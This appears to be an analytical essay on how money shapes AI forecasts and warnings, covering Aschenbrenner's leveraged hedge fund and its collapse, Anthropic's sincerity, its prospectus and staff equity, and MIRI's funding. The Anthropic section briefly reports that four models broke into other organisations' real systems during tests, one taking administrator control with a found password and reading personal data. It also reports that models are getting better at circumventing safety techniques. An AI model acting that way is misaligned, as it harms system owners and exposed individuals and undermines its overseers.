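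Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn* reports that the fund gained about 200 percent in 2025 and another 270 percent in the first five months of 2026. By then it held more than $20 billion, about a fifth of it in Anthropic. In late July, according to The Decoder, Aschenbrenner reported a gain of 439 percent for the first half of the year and called on investors to add money by 1 August.

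The fund nearly collapsed the following week. Traders had begun to doubt that spending on AI infrastructure would pay off, and some memory-chip shares fell 30 percent. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that the fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own capital. Its banks demanded more collateral, and rival traders who had worked out what it owned bet that it would have to sell. On 30 July Citadel, a rival hedge fund, bought most of the publicly traded shares the fund held at more than 10 percent below the market price.

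That day Aschenbrenner wrote to investors that the fund had lost 67 percent in July but was still up 80 percent for the year, according to Sen and Saini (2026), who saw the letter. "We let you down this month," he said. Fortune (2026) reported that Jane Street, a trading firm that had invested in the fund, lost roughly $15 billion in July as the fund's troubles pushed down share prices.

The fund lost 67 percent in July and had about $10 billion left, so it must have started the month with about $30 billion. But The Decoder, citing CNBC, put its peak at $45 billion, and The Free Press put its loss at roughly $35 billion in two weeks. Either the fund grew by half in early July or the $45 billion includes something else, such as borrowed money.

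Investors' results depended heavily on when they joined. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026) reported that the fund was still up 88.5 percent after fees for the year to September. Someone who invested at the start of 2025 would therefore still have had more than five times their money, while someone who invested at the start of July 2026 would have lost about two-thirds. These figures do not include a further fall in AI shares in October.

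By November the fund managed more than $10 billion and had about 30 employees, up from eight in June, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026). Aschenbrenner was looking for a chief risk officer. He was also talking to banks about new loans, four months after telling investors that the fund had stopped borrowing.

### Belief pays first

Aschenbrenner described the incentive in a podcast that accompanied the launch. "If AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x," he said. AGI is "priced in" when share prices reflect its expected arrival.

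Suppose a share in a chip maker will be worth $1,000 if AGI arrives by 2030 and $100 if it doesn't. If investors think the chance is 5 percent, they should pay about $145, ignoring interest. If a persuasive essay raises their estimate to 20 percent, the price rises to $280. Anyone who already owned the share has nearly doubled their money and can sell before anyone can test the forecast.

By 2026, other investors were reacting to Aschenbrenner's purchases as well as his writing. Hedgeweek reports that shares in T1 Energy, a renewable-energy manufacturer, rose more than 20 percent in one day in May after the fund disclosed a stake. A trading app had also begun letting customers copy the fund's disclosed holdings. This attention raised the value of the shares the fund held, but in July it also helped rival traders bet against them.

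A fund manager can keep the fees earned on a rise in share prices even if the prices later fall. The fund's terms do not appear to be public, so this example uses a traditional arrangement of 2 percent of assets a year plus 20 percent of any gain. On a $20 billion fund, the 2 percent fee is $400 million a year. If the shares rise 30 percent in the first year, the manager also receives $1.2 billion of the $6 billion gain. If the shares return to their original price in the second year, the manager earns only the 2 percent fee, which is now about $490 million. Over the two years, the manager collects about $2.1 billion and the investors lose about $1.7 billion.

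A manager who leaves those fees in the fund can still lose them. A spokesperson told Goldman in 2025 that Aschenbrenner had almost all of his net worth invested in the fund. If that was still true in July 2026, he lost about two-thirds of that money along with his investors.

### How a correct forecast can still ruin a fund

If a fund has $10 billion from investors, borrows $30 billion and buys $40 billion of shares, it holds $4 of shares for every $1 from investors, which is leverage of four to one. A 25 percent fall in the shares would then cost $10 billion, all of the investors' money. If the fund had borrowed $40 billion and bought $50 billion of shares, a 20 percent fall would have caused the same loss.

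The fund's banks can force it to sell shares well before that point. After a 10 percent fall, the shares are worth $36 billion and the fund still owes $30 billion, which leaves $6 billion of its own capital, a ratio of six to one. If the banks allow no more than four to one, the fund can keep only $24 billion of shares and must sell the other $12 billion, a third of what it holds. Large sales push the price down further and can force more sales. Even if prices then recover completely, the fund's capital returns only to about $8.7 billion, because it no longer owns the shares it sold.

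The market rallied when Citadel took over the holdings, although no new information had emerged that day about when AI would match human researchers. Sosnick (2026), in *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation*, attributes the rally to the removal of a forced seller.

Knab (2026), in *Damodaran on Situational Awareness*, reports a similar diagnosis from Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University. Damodaran blames the size of the bets that conviction encouraged, not the bet on AI itself. The investor Cliff Asness told The Free Press, "You never go full Kelly". The Kelly formula gives the share of a bettor's money to stake on each bet in a long series so that the money grows as fast as possible. For an even-money bet with probability *p* of winning, that share is 2*p* − 1.

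Someone who is 80 percent sure of winning should therefore stake 60 percent of their money each time. If the true chance is 60 percent, they should stake only 20 percent. A person who keeps staking 60 percent will typically lose about 8 percent of their money per bet, even though every bet is in their favour. Overconfidence can bankrupt an investor whose forecasts are better than average, though it does an author very little harm.

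### Sincerity and promotion

Sholto Douglas, a friend of Aschenbrenner's who works at Anthropic, told Goldman that Aschenbrenner was putting his money where his mouth was. Investing nearly all one's wealth is good evidence of belief, and far more persuasive than Kapor and Kurzweil's $20,000 bet, but it mainly shows that Aschenbrenner expected AI shares to rise. Chip makers could sell just as much in 2026 whether AGI was due in 2027 or 2037, so he didn't need to believe his own dates to run the fund.

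Aschenbrenner also had less to fear from being wrong than most people who stake their savings. He has repeated a friend's joke that the firm was a perfect hedge for him, because he would be rich if AGI came soon and his skills lost their value, and he would still be young and clever if it didn't.

Some AI-safety researchers see the fund as a betrayal. A former OpenAI governance researcher told Goldman that people who worry about extinction "basically think he sold out". A discussion on chanamessinger's Effective Altruism Forum page raised the concern that the fund's incentives would probably favour progress over slowing down for safety, because its backers seemed more interested in technological progress than in AI's risks.

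Some of the essay's advice would help the kinds of company the fund later invested in. Aschenbrenner urged the US to relax climate commitments and speed up permits for power plants. *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026) describes the fund's later bets on electricity. Other parts of the essay are harder to explain as promotion. The government takeover of AI companies that it discusses could be bad for their shareholders, and its warning that a failure to control superintelligence "could easily be catastrophic" invites regulation.

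An investor can buy shares out of honest belief and then fall into motivated reasoning about them. Aschenbrenner's later statements therefore deserve more skepticism than the essay. When he badly needed his investors to stay, he said in the July letter that the fundamentals behind his portfolio were still strengthening. He has since praised Anthropic's valuation while owning a large stake in it.

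### The fund's returns as evidence about AI

The fund's high returns before July show that Aschenbrenner bought the right kind of share at the right time, but they don't prove, as admirers could have claimed, that he understood the future. Leverage multiplies an ordinary rise in share prices, just as it multiplies a fall. At four to one, and ignoring interest, a fund gains 270 percent when its shares rise by 67.5 percent. Many investors who had never read the essay also owned rising chip shares. AI shares could have boomed either because AGI was near or because investors wrongly thought it was.

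Neither the boom nor the crash should change a reader's mind much. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reader gives the essay's central forecast a 20 percent chance. A boom in AI shares is 80 percent likely if the forecast is true and 50 percent likely if it is false, so seeing one raises the estimate to 29 percent. A sharp crash at some point along the way is 50 percent likely if the forecast is true and 60 percent likely if it is false, so seeing the crash as well lowers the estimate to 25 percent, slightly above the original 20. The reader would learn far more from seeing whether AI can do a researcher's job.

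### Applying the five questions

Wealthy individuals and institutions pay Aschenbrenner to invest their money. In the short run his income depends on what other investors believe about AI, and only over many years on whether AI develops as he predicted. This gives him a reason to make AI sound imminent and profitable. He has a particularly strong interest in Anthropic, since the fund's stake in the company was worth an estimated $5 billion in November. Roytburg reported in July that Aschenbrenner was about to marry the chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive.

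Aschenbrenner says he gave up close to $1 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. This was a real sacrifice, and it left him free to write. But a 2 percent fee on even the fund's original $225 million would bring in $4.5 million a year. With the fund's income included, the sacrifice adds little to his credibility by the test set out earlier.

The fund faces more outside checks than a lecture business does. Banks can call in loans, investors can eventually leave, and US regulators require it to publish some of its shareholdings. These checks can show whether the fund is losing money, but published scorecards like Dubach's are a better test of whether its manager's forecasts are sound. The scorecards support giving real weight to what Aschenbrenner writes about computing, less to his dates for electricity, and very little to his predictions about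 governments. He is considering raising more money in 2027, and investors may have to decide before the year ends and they know whether his best-known forecast came true.

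## AI companies that warn of catastrophe: sincere alarm or advertising

Anthropic sells AI models called Claude and warns that AI could cause a catastrophe. Aschenbrenner's fund owns about $5 billion of its shares. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. In 2023, Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

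Companies rarely warn that their own products could cause a catastrophe, and critics suspect a commercial motive. Some say the warnings are advertising, because they make the product seem powerful and the company seem careful. Others say the warnings invite rules that shut out competitors, because a large company can afford lawyers and safety tests that a start-up can't. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator ends up serving the industry it should restrain. The two accusations need different evidence, because advertising has to persuade customers, investors or recruits, while capture depends on persuading lawmakers.

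### Baptists and bootleggers

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the best-known case for regulatory capture in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He borrowed the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" from the economist Bruce Yandle and applied it to Prohibition. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was ruining society, and bootleggers because they could sell illegal liquor at a higher price. In AI, he says, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear the technology, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government protected a few approved companies from start-ups and from open-source models, which anyone can download. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and cites the banking reforms after 2008, which he says left the biggest banks bigger.

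A fixed regulatory cost burdens small developers more than large ones. If a new law required every developer to spend $10 million a year on safety audits, a start-up with annual sales of $20 million would lose half its revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share prospectus, reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The audits would take less than 0.1% of that.

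Andreessen also wrote that people who are paid to spread panic about AI are probably bootleggers. He has a financial motive too, but to play down the risk. His firm invests in AI start-ups, which would gain from light regulation, and he sat on the board of Meta, which was giving away its models. His firm had also bought shares in OpenAI, so it stood to make some money even if he was right about regulatory capture. None of this refutes his argument, but it is a reason to discount his reassurance, just as readers would discount an AI executive's alarm.

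Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an essay for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that warnings of catastrophe produced too few rules, rather than too many as Andreessen feared. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. AI companies, in Kayser-Bril's account, talk instead about future catastrophes, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the companies themselves can control what they have built.

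Kayser-Bril's main evidence is that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in September 2023, praised voluntary rules moments later and afterwards pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. This shows that a politician can repeat the warning and also favour weaker rules, but not that the warning led her to favour them. The Commission's original proposal of 2021 had no extra duties for the most capable general-purpose models, but the Act that the EU adopted in 2024 did, and those duties fall on the companies that had given the warnings.

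Kayser-Bril is more persuasive about Elon Musk, who signed a call in March 2023 to pause training of the most powerful models. Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, the same month. AlgorithmWatch also has an interest, since it campaigns on present harms and has to compete for attention with warnings of extinction.

### What each explanation predicts

| | Sincere alarm | Advertising | Shutting out rivals |
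|---|---|---|---|
| When the warnings begin | Before there is anything to sell | When there is a product or a share to sell | When lawmakers are considering rules |
| Who gives them | People who have thought about the danger, at any company | Any company whose customers they impress | Large companies that can afford to comply |
| Which laws the company backs | Laws that restrict the company itself | Few, because talk is enough | Laws that cost small companies most |
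| What happens if customers dislike them | They continue | They fade | They continue if the rules are worth more than the lost sales |

The timing of some early warnings suggests that they were sincere. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011, when the company was a year old and had no product. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", ten months before he and others announced OpenAI.

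But people without customers may still need donors. By May 2015 Altman was proposing to Musk the project that became OpenAI, and Musk paid for much of it because he feared what Google might build. Someone whose warning attracts a founding donor gains from being believed, as does someone whose warning attracts a customer. Legg's statement is therefore slightly better evidence than Altman's, although DeepMind also had early investors who worried about AI.

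Most leaders of the largest technology companies have played down fears about AI, which suggests that warnings are not a good way to sell technology. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, Jeff Bezos of Amazon called them overhyped in 2018, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving soon. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia has probably profited more than any other from AI, compared the technology to a microwave oven. In *Genius Makers* (2021), the journalist Cade Metz describes a dinner in 2014 at which Zuckerberg tried to talk Elon Musk out of his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

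This is strong evidence against an industry-wide plot, and it suggests that at least one chief executive expected warnings to bring unwelcome rules. It is weaker evidence about any single company, because a cautious reputation may be worth more to a young laboratory with one product than to Amazon.

Altman's tone has changed with his circumstances. He became more cheerful as OpenAI grew, saying in 2023 that he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. The advertising explanation predicts this if frightening talk had begun to repel customers or officials, though he may have changed his mind. But at a conference in November 2026 he called the race between AI companies "a bad thing" and asked for more caution, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first* (2026). OpenAI had by then postponed its plan to sell shares to the public.

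### Bills and political money

A company's position on a particular bill is better evidence of its sincerity than its opinion of regulation in general. In 2024 Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have made developers of the largest models responsible for preventing catastrophes. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them and then cautiously supported the bill, which the governor vetoed.

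Anthropic backed a milder Californian law, SB 53, which passed in 2025. Most of its duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company that wanted to crush start-ups would be unlikely to back a law that exempts them from most of its duties, so Andreessen's argument fits this case badly. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a public reply to a critic in which Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed, at a time when supporting AI regulation was politically dangerous.

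Other evidence suggests that Anthropic wants rules that are easier for it to follow. Critics whose case appears in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, accuse the company of supporting oversight in public while lobbying against independent agencies, mandatory safety plans and enforcement before harm occurs. They also say that co-founder Jack Clark wrongly claimed that New York's RAISE Act would hurt small companies. If that claim was self-serving, Anthropic was trying to reduce its own regulatory burden, since a company using regulation to weaken smaller competitors would have welcomed a law that hurt them.

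In 2026 someone leaked a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted. The bill would have overridden many state laws. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei has conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

Its support for limits on chip exports to China is much harder to interpret, because the limits hold back Chinese competitors but would also appeal to someone who feared that an authoritarian government might get powerful AI first.

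Most of the political money whose donors and aims are clear has gone to groups that favour lighter regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that wants a single national policy on AI in place of stricter state laws, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among its main donors. By February 2026 Meta had put about $65 million into its own political groups. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These figures predate most of the campaign for the November elections, so the final totals must be higher.

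Several of these donors have been spending heavily to oppose strict rules, which would be against their own interests if such rules protected large AI companies. They apparently expect regulation to hurt them more than it hurts their rivals. Anthropic may have judged differently because it is more worried about AI's dangers, or because it expects to cope with the rules better than Meta would. Its gift was little more than 0.1 percent of one quarter's revenue, which is too small to show which explanation is right.

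### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. The IPO raised about $81 billion, the most ever, and a private sale raised another $26 billion. The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and the shares closed that day at $97.17 (The Straits Times, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Five days later they fell below the offer price (Dina, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, 2026). On 4 December they closed at $91.88 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*, 2026).

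A company that sells shares in the United States must first publish a prospectus that lists what could go wrong. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic's list is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. Anthropic wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people within the company share this concern. It added that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, so its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline". It also told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

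The State of AI, a newsletter, argues that the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are more credible than the company's earlier ones. On this view, talking about extinction had done the company little harm and helped it stand out, whereas investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. The argument is only partly right, because a company is much more likely to be punished for leaving out a risk than for listing one that never occurs, so lawyers list nearly everything. The prospectus shows that Anthropic's managers thought the danger too serious to omit, but it is weak evidence of how likely they think it is.

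Anthropic's account of past incidents is better evidence of sincerity. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. One of them used a password it had found to take administrator control, then read somebody's personal information. A company might want customers to know that its model is good at breaking into computers, but it would not want to advertise that the model had broken into systems it had no permission to enter.

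The flotation was also a good test of whether Anthropic uses warnings of extinction to impress investors, because it had never addressed so many of them. Mowshowitz found that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, treats the problem of controlling AI as fairly ordinary and makes the company sound as normal as its mission allows. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus contains little about the risks to everyone else. If Anthropic thought such warnings helped sell shares, it would have given them more prominence. The restraint also suggests that Anthropic adjusts its tone to its audience, which is a reason to compare what it tells investors with what it tells the public.

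The effect on ordinary customers is harder to see. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use it for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. That commercial risk comes from restricting a product, not from warning about extinction, and some customers may trust Anthropic more because of the restrictions.

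### When a warning is also an advertisement

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and withheld the full version for fear that people would misuse it. The announcement made the model famous. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July, and OpenAI released the full model in November. The researchers may have been sincere, but withholding the model would also have made sense as publicity.

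The same difficulty applies to Anthropic's decision to delay a model called Mythos, which Amodei cites in his reply as a sacrifice. If a model is too dangerous to release, it must be very capable, and customers will want it more. Only the cost of the delay can distinguish sincere alarm from advertising. A company seeking publicity would end the delay once the lost sales outweighed the value of the publicity, so a delay beyond that point would suggest sincere alarm. Outsiders seldom know enough about a company's sales forecasts to tell when that point has passed.

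Amodei's call in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down is just as ambiguous. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* he wrote that building the technology too fast is reckless, and that not building it deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will by itself give outside evaluators access to its work, but will not slow down unless others do. A company near the front of the race gains if everybody agrees to slow down, because it keeps its place. But a sincerely worried company would ask for the same agreement, since stopping alone might hand the lead to someone less careful.

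Before he rang the opening bell on the day of the flotation, Amodei went further, saying that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would not bend to business or political pressure. If a rival releases a better model while Anthropic is still testing its own, the public will be able to see whether he meant it. The latest version of the company's safety policy has already dropped a similar commitment, to slow or stop on its own when it cannot show that the risks are under control. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility.

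### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before Anthropic went public, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, the charity behind the 2023 extinction statement, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They say the company uses "safety branding" to appeal to investors, employees and the public, has quietly weakened its safety pledges, and has lobbied for self-serving regulation. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), published in the charity's own newsletter.

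The statement combines the advertising and capture arguments, but many of its signatories think Anthropic's warnings are true. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a charity that warns of extinction, agrees that AI could kill everyone, but he objects to a company building it while believing this. People can advertise with a belief they sincerely hold, and proof that Amodei is frightened would not address Soares's objection.

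Other signatories, including Guillaume Verdon (known online as Beff Jezos), want AI to advance faster. Constantin (2026) notes this mix of signatories in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. People with such different views are unlikely to have copied their opinion of Anthropic from one another, which makes the part they agree on more credible. But several have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin and Thomas Wolf help run AI companies that may gain if Anthropic loses its reputation, and the Center for AI Safety depends on donors who care about the danger of AI.

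If Anthropic's warnings were meant to keep the goodwill of the AI-safety movement, they have stopped working. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day it went public. A spokesperson replied that the company remains committed to making AI companies compete on safety.

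### Jacob Coxon's resignation

One of the protesters was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic in September after four months. In a post viewed more than 115 million times, he wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology could wipe out humanity before 2030, and that this was no marketing stunt. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that Coxon's first shares would have vested after six months. He told her that he therefore had nothing to gain by raising Anthropic's valuation.

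He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and could have profited if customers left Anthropic for its main rival. But he warned about the whole industry, so people who believed him would have had little reason to switch to OpenAI. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep ahead of competitors, which he would have been unlikely to say if he wanted only to damage the company. Like Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked his OpenAI equity to be free to criticise the company, he spoke against his own interest.

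Coxon's resignation is very good evidence that he meant what he wrote. It shows much less about the danger itself, because Anthropic has about 5,300 employees. If each employee had a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning with a public warning when there was good evidence inside the company of a serious danger, and a 1 in 2,000 chance when there wasn't, at least one such resignation would be 99 percent likely in the first case and 93 percent likely in the second. A reader who had put the chance of good evidence at 20 percent should then raise it only to about 21 percent, though ten such resignations would be much stronger evidence of danger.

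The reply of Evan Hubinger, a colleague who stayed, may be more informative. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic does not yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Saying this publicly ten weeks before the company's share sale does not fit any obvious sales strategy.

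### Should safety staff own shares?

Anthropic's employees hold equity worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of $44 million each, NPR reports. If that total includes the seven founders, who have more than $20 billion apiece, the average for the other employees is at most about $17 million. Those employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading. An employee who still held $15 million in shares after selling would lose $750,000 if a safety delay cut the price by 5 percent.

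In November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was leaving the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. In the announcement, he wrote that AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He still planned to accept equity for the time being, because he wanted money to give away, for his own freedom and security, and perhaps for raising children. He said he would try to stay comfortable with the shares losing their value, and might give them up later.

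A reader objected in the comments that refusing equity is one of the most basic precautions for such a job, because someone who judges whether Claude is safe should not stand to lose a fortune by deciding that it isn't. An Anthropic employee replied that he didn't notice his shares influencing him when he argued internally for things that would cost the company money. He thought his friends, his status and the pleasure of being an insider biased him, and that equity added only a tiny fraction to this. Another reader answered that people aren't aware of everything that affects their decisions.

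The experiments by Moore and colleagues give some support to both positions. The advisers in the experiments noticed little of their own bias, but they were biased even when paid a fixed fee. This fits the employee's view that belonging to a side matters more than the form of payment. Taking away the shares would probably leave much of the bias in place.

Some employees have promised part of their equity to charity. One wrote that he had made a legally binding pledge to donate half of his, the most that Anthropic would match, and that the company adds three shares for each one its earliest employees donate. Such pledges remove much of the motive of personal gain, but a conflict of interest remains because donors still want the shares to rise to fund their causes. With the three-to-one match, a cause loses four times as much money when the share price falls as it would without the match.

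Another participant pointed out that equity can make a warning more persuasive inside the company. A colleague who says "this will cost me as much as you" is arguing against their own financial interest, and their coworkers know it. Outsiders can't easily tell what is good for Anthropic's share price, so they see the same shares as a reason to doubt the warning.

Carlsmith considered whether companies should pay safety staff in cash instead of equity. If this meant paying them less than other employees, good researchers might move to making models more powerful. Cash of equal value avoids that problem and seems the best arrangement for people who decide whether a model is safe to release. They would still depend on Anthropic for a salary, but advising a delay would no longer reduce their savings.

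### How far to believe the warnings

Anthropic gets money from customers and investors. Customers find out within weeks whether Claude does their work, so the income from them depends partly on accuracy, while the share price depends on beliefs about the next decade. Both give the company an incentive to predict that AI will soon be very powerful, so such predictions deserve the same discount as Aschenbrenner's. The effect on its warnings is less clear, because alarm attracts recruits such as Coxon, who joined for the company's reputation for safety, but may frighten away officials and some buyers.

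Anthropic has sacrificed government business, among other things, but has still become one of the most valuable companies in the world. The checks on it are also weaker than they look. A trust with no financial stake can appoint four of the seven directors, but the founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could use this power to win a dispute over whether to delay a model. Unlike investors, members of the public who own no shares can't sue over a false statement in the prospectus.

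An executive's general statement that AI might kill everyone is only weak evidence that the danger is serious. If he would say it 80 percent of the time when the danger is serious and 60 percent of the time when it isn't, hearing it should raise a 20 percent estimate of the probability of serious danger to 25 percent. Huang's comparison with a microwave oven is about equally weak evidence that the danger isn't serious. Specific admissions that embarrass the company, such as the disclosure that four models broke into real systems, deserve much more weight.

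## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and other charities that warn of extinction

Charities that warn of extinction need donors who believe the warning, though they have no AI model to sell. The best-known example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Its president, Nate Soares, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for this in their 2025 bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

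### From building superintelligence to opposing it

MIRI started with nearly the opposite aim. Yudkowsky, then 20, founded it in 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its stated mission was to create a friendly AI that could improve itself, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Within about a year, Yudkowsky had decided that a superintelligent machine would not automatically treat people well. He has said that he told this to the institute's main backer, who had been paying for an all-out effort to build such a machine. He could have lost that funding, so telling the backer is good evidence that he meant it.

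Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became an important donor in the winter of 2005–06, when he matched $100,000 of other people's gifts. In 2006 he and Ray Kurzweil helped the institute start an annual conference, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*. Singularity University (2012) announced in December 2012 that it had bought the conference but did not disclose the price. The tax returns summarised in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* list $332,324 from sales of assets in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013, which may or may not include the price. Income from the institute's programmes fell from $295,086 in 2012 to $1,203 in 2013. Since then MIRI has funded itself almost entirely from gifts and money saved from them.

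| Period | Main donors | Gifts per year | Spending per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–16 | Thiel and other individuals; a first grant from Open Philanthropy in 2016 | $0.7–2.3 million | $0.6–1.8 million |
| 2017–20 | Open Philanthropy and cryptocurrency investors | $4.5–7.6 million | $2.1–7.7 million |
| 2021 | Cryptocurrency investors | $25.8 million | $6.8 million |
| 2022–24 | No fundraising campaign | $0.6–1.6 million | $5.3–6.9 million |
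| December 2025 to early 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz, an anonymous donor and about 350 others | $16.3 million in all | About $8 million planned for 2026 |

About 42 percent of what donors gave MIRI between 2010 and 2024 came in 2021, during a cryptocurrency boom. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists a total of $15.9 million from Open Philanthropy and $5.4 million from Vitalik Buterin, who invented the cryptocurrency Ethereum. But an anonymous Ethereum investor who gave in 2018 and 2021 comes first on the list of largest donors in MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*. That list seems to be in order of size, so this person probably gave more than Open Philanthropy. MIRI's income has therefore depended on a few rich people and the price of Ethereum, as well as on fear of AI.

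### Salaries and royalties

In 2024 MIRI paid Yudkowsky $599,970, slightly more than all the gifts it received that year. The money had to come largely from savings. Soares earned $236,614 and the chief executive, Malo Bourgon, earned $241,531. Yudkowsky's pay had been $188,233 in 2022 and roughly tripled in 2023. People who defended the increase in an online discussion said a donor had wanted to spend money this way.

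Yudkowsky has also said that he received a gift of cryptocurrency, separately from MIRI, partly so that he would have enough savings to feel free to change his mind. The gift should make him more independent of MIRI, because he has less reason to protect a salary he can afford to lose. It could also make him more grateful to the donor, who presumably already liked his views.

MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), its tax return for 2024, states that the board compared salaries elsewhere before setting the pay of officers and directors, and that anyone with a conflict stayed out of the discussion and the vote. Such recusal goes further than disclosure. Three of the five directors count as independent, and MIRI doesn't pay them. Two of them, Blake Borgeson and Edwin Evans, have each given it more than $500,000. They have a strong reason to stop MIRI wasting money, but people who have given that much are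 unlikely to doubt its basic message.

The book has earned its authors little or nothing so far. In *What are your incentives and conflicts of interest, as authors?*, Soares and Yudkowsky explain that they spent the whole advance on publicity and that royalties repay MIRI for staff time. If the book ever covers most of those costs, their contract lets them share further profits with MIRI, but they don't expect this. MIRI (2025) reported that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it had brought in, even though it reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list.

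Royalties therefore don't explain the book well. Donations explain it better, and the authors admit that the book may attract them. Their statement of interests is more complete than most futurists', since it covers the advance, the royalties, the profit-sharing clause and the source of their salaries. They add that a biased person who says it is raining doesn't make it sunny, but few readers can check a claim about superintelligence as easily as they can check the weather.

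### Why a charity needs both alarm and hope

A donor who wants to prevent extinction has to believe that the danger is real and that the charity can reduce it. Suppose one charity puts the risk of extinction at 50 percent and says its work could remove a hundredth of that risk, or half a percentage point. Another puts the risk at 99 percent but thinks its work could remove only a thousandth of it, or about a tenth of a point. A donor who believes both charities should think the first is about five times as good a use of the money, even though the second is far more alarming.

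The message that raises the most money is therefore that the danger is great and the charity knows what to do about it. MIRI's 2025 appeal came close to this, quoting the book's statement that "the default outcome is lethal, but the situation is not hopeless" and asking for money to hire more people to explain the danger and draft an international agreement to halt the race. The statement may also be true, but it can't be tested yet because nobody has built a superintelligence.

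For several years before that, MIRI had undermined its own case for donations. From 2000 until about 2022, its main work was technical research on how to build superintelligence safely. In the early 2020s, Yudkowsky announced that he no longer expected such research to succeed in time, and in 2022 he published a long, discouraging essay, "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". A charity that wanted to maximise its income would hardly tell its donors that two decades of work had failed and that success was now very unlikely.

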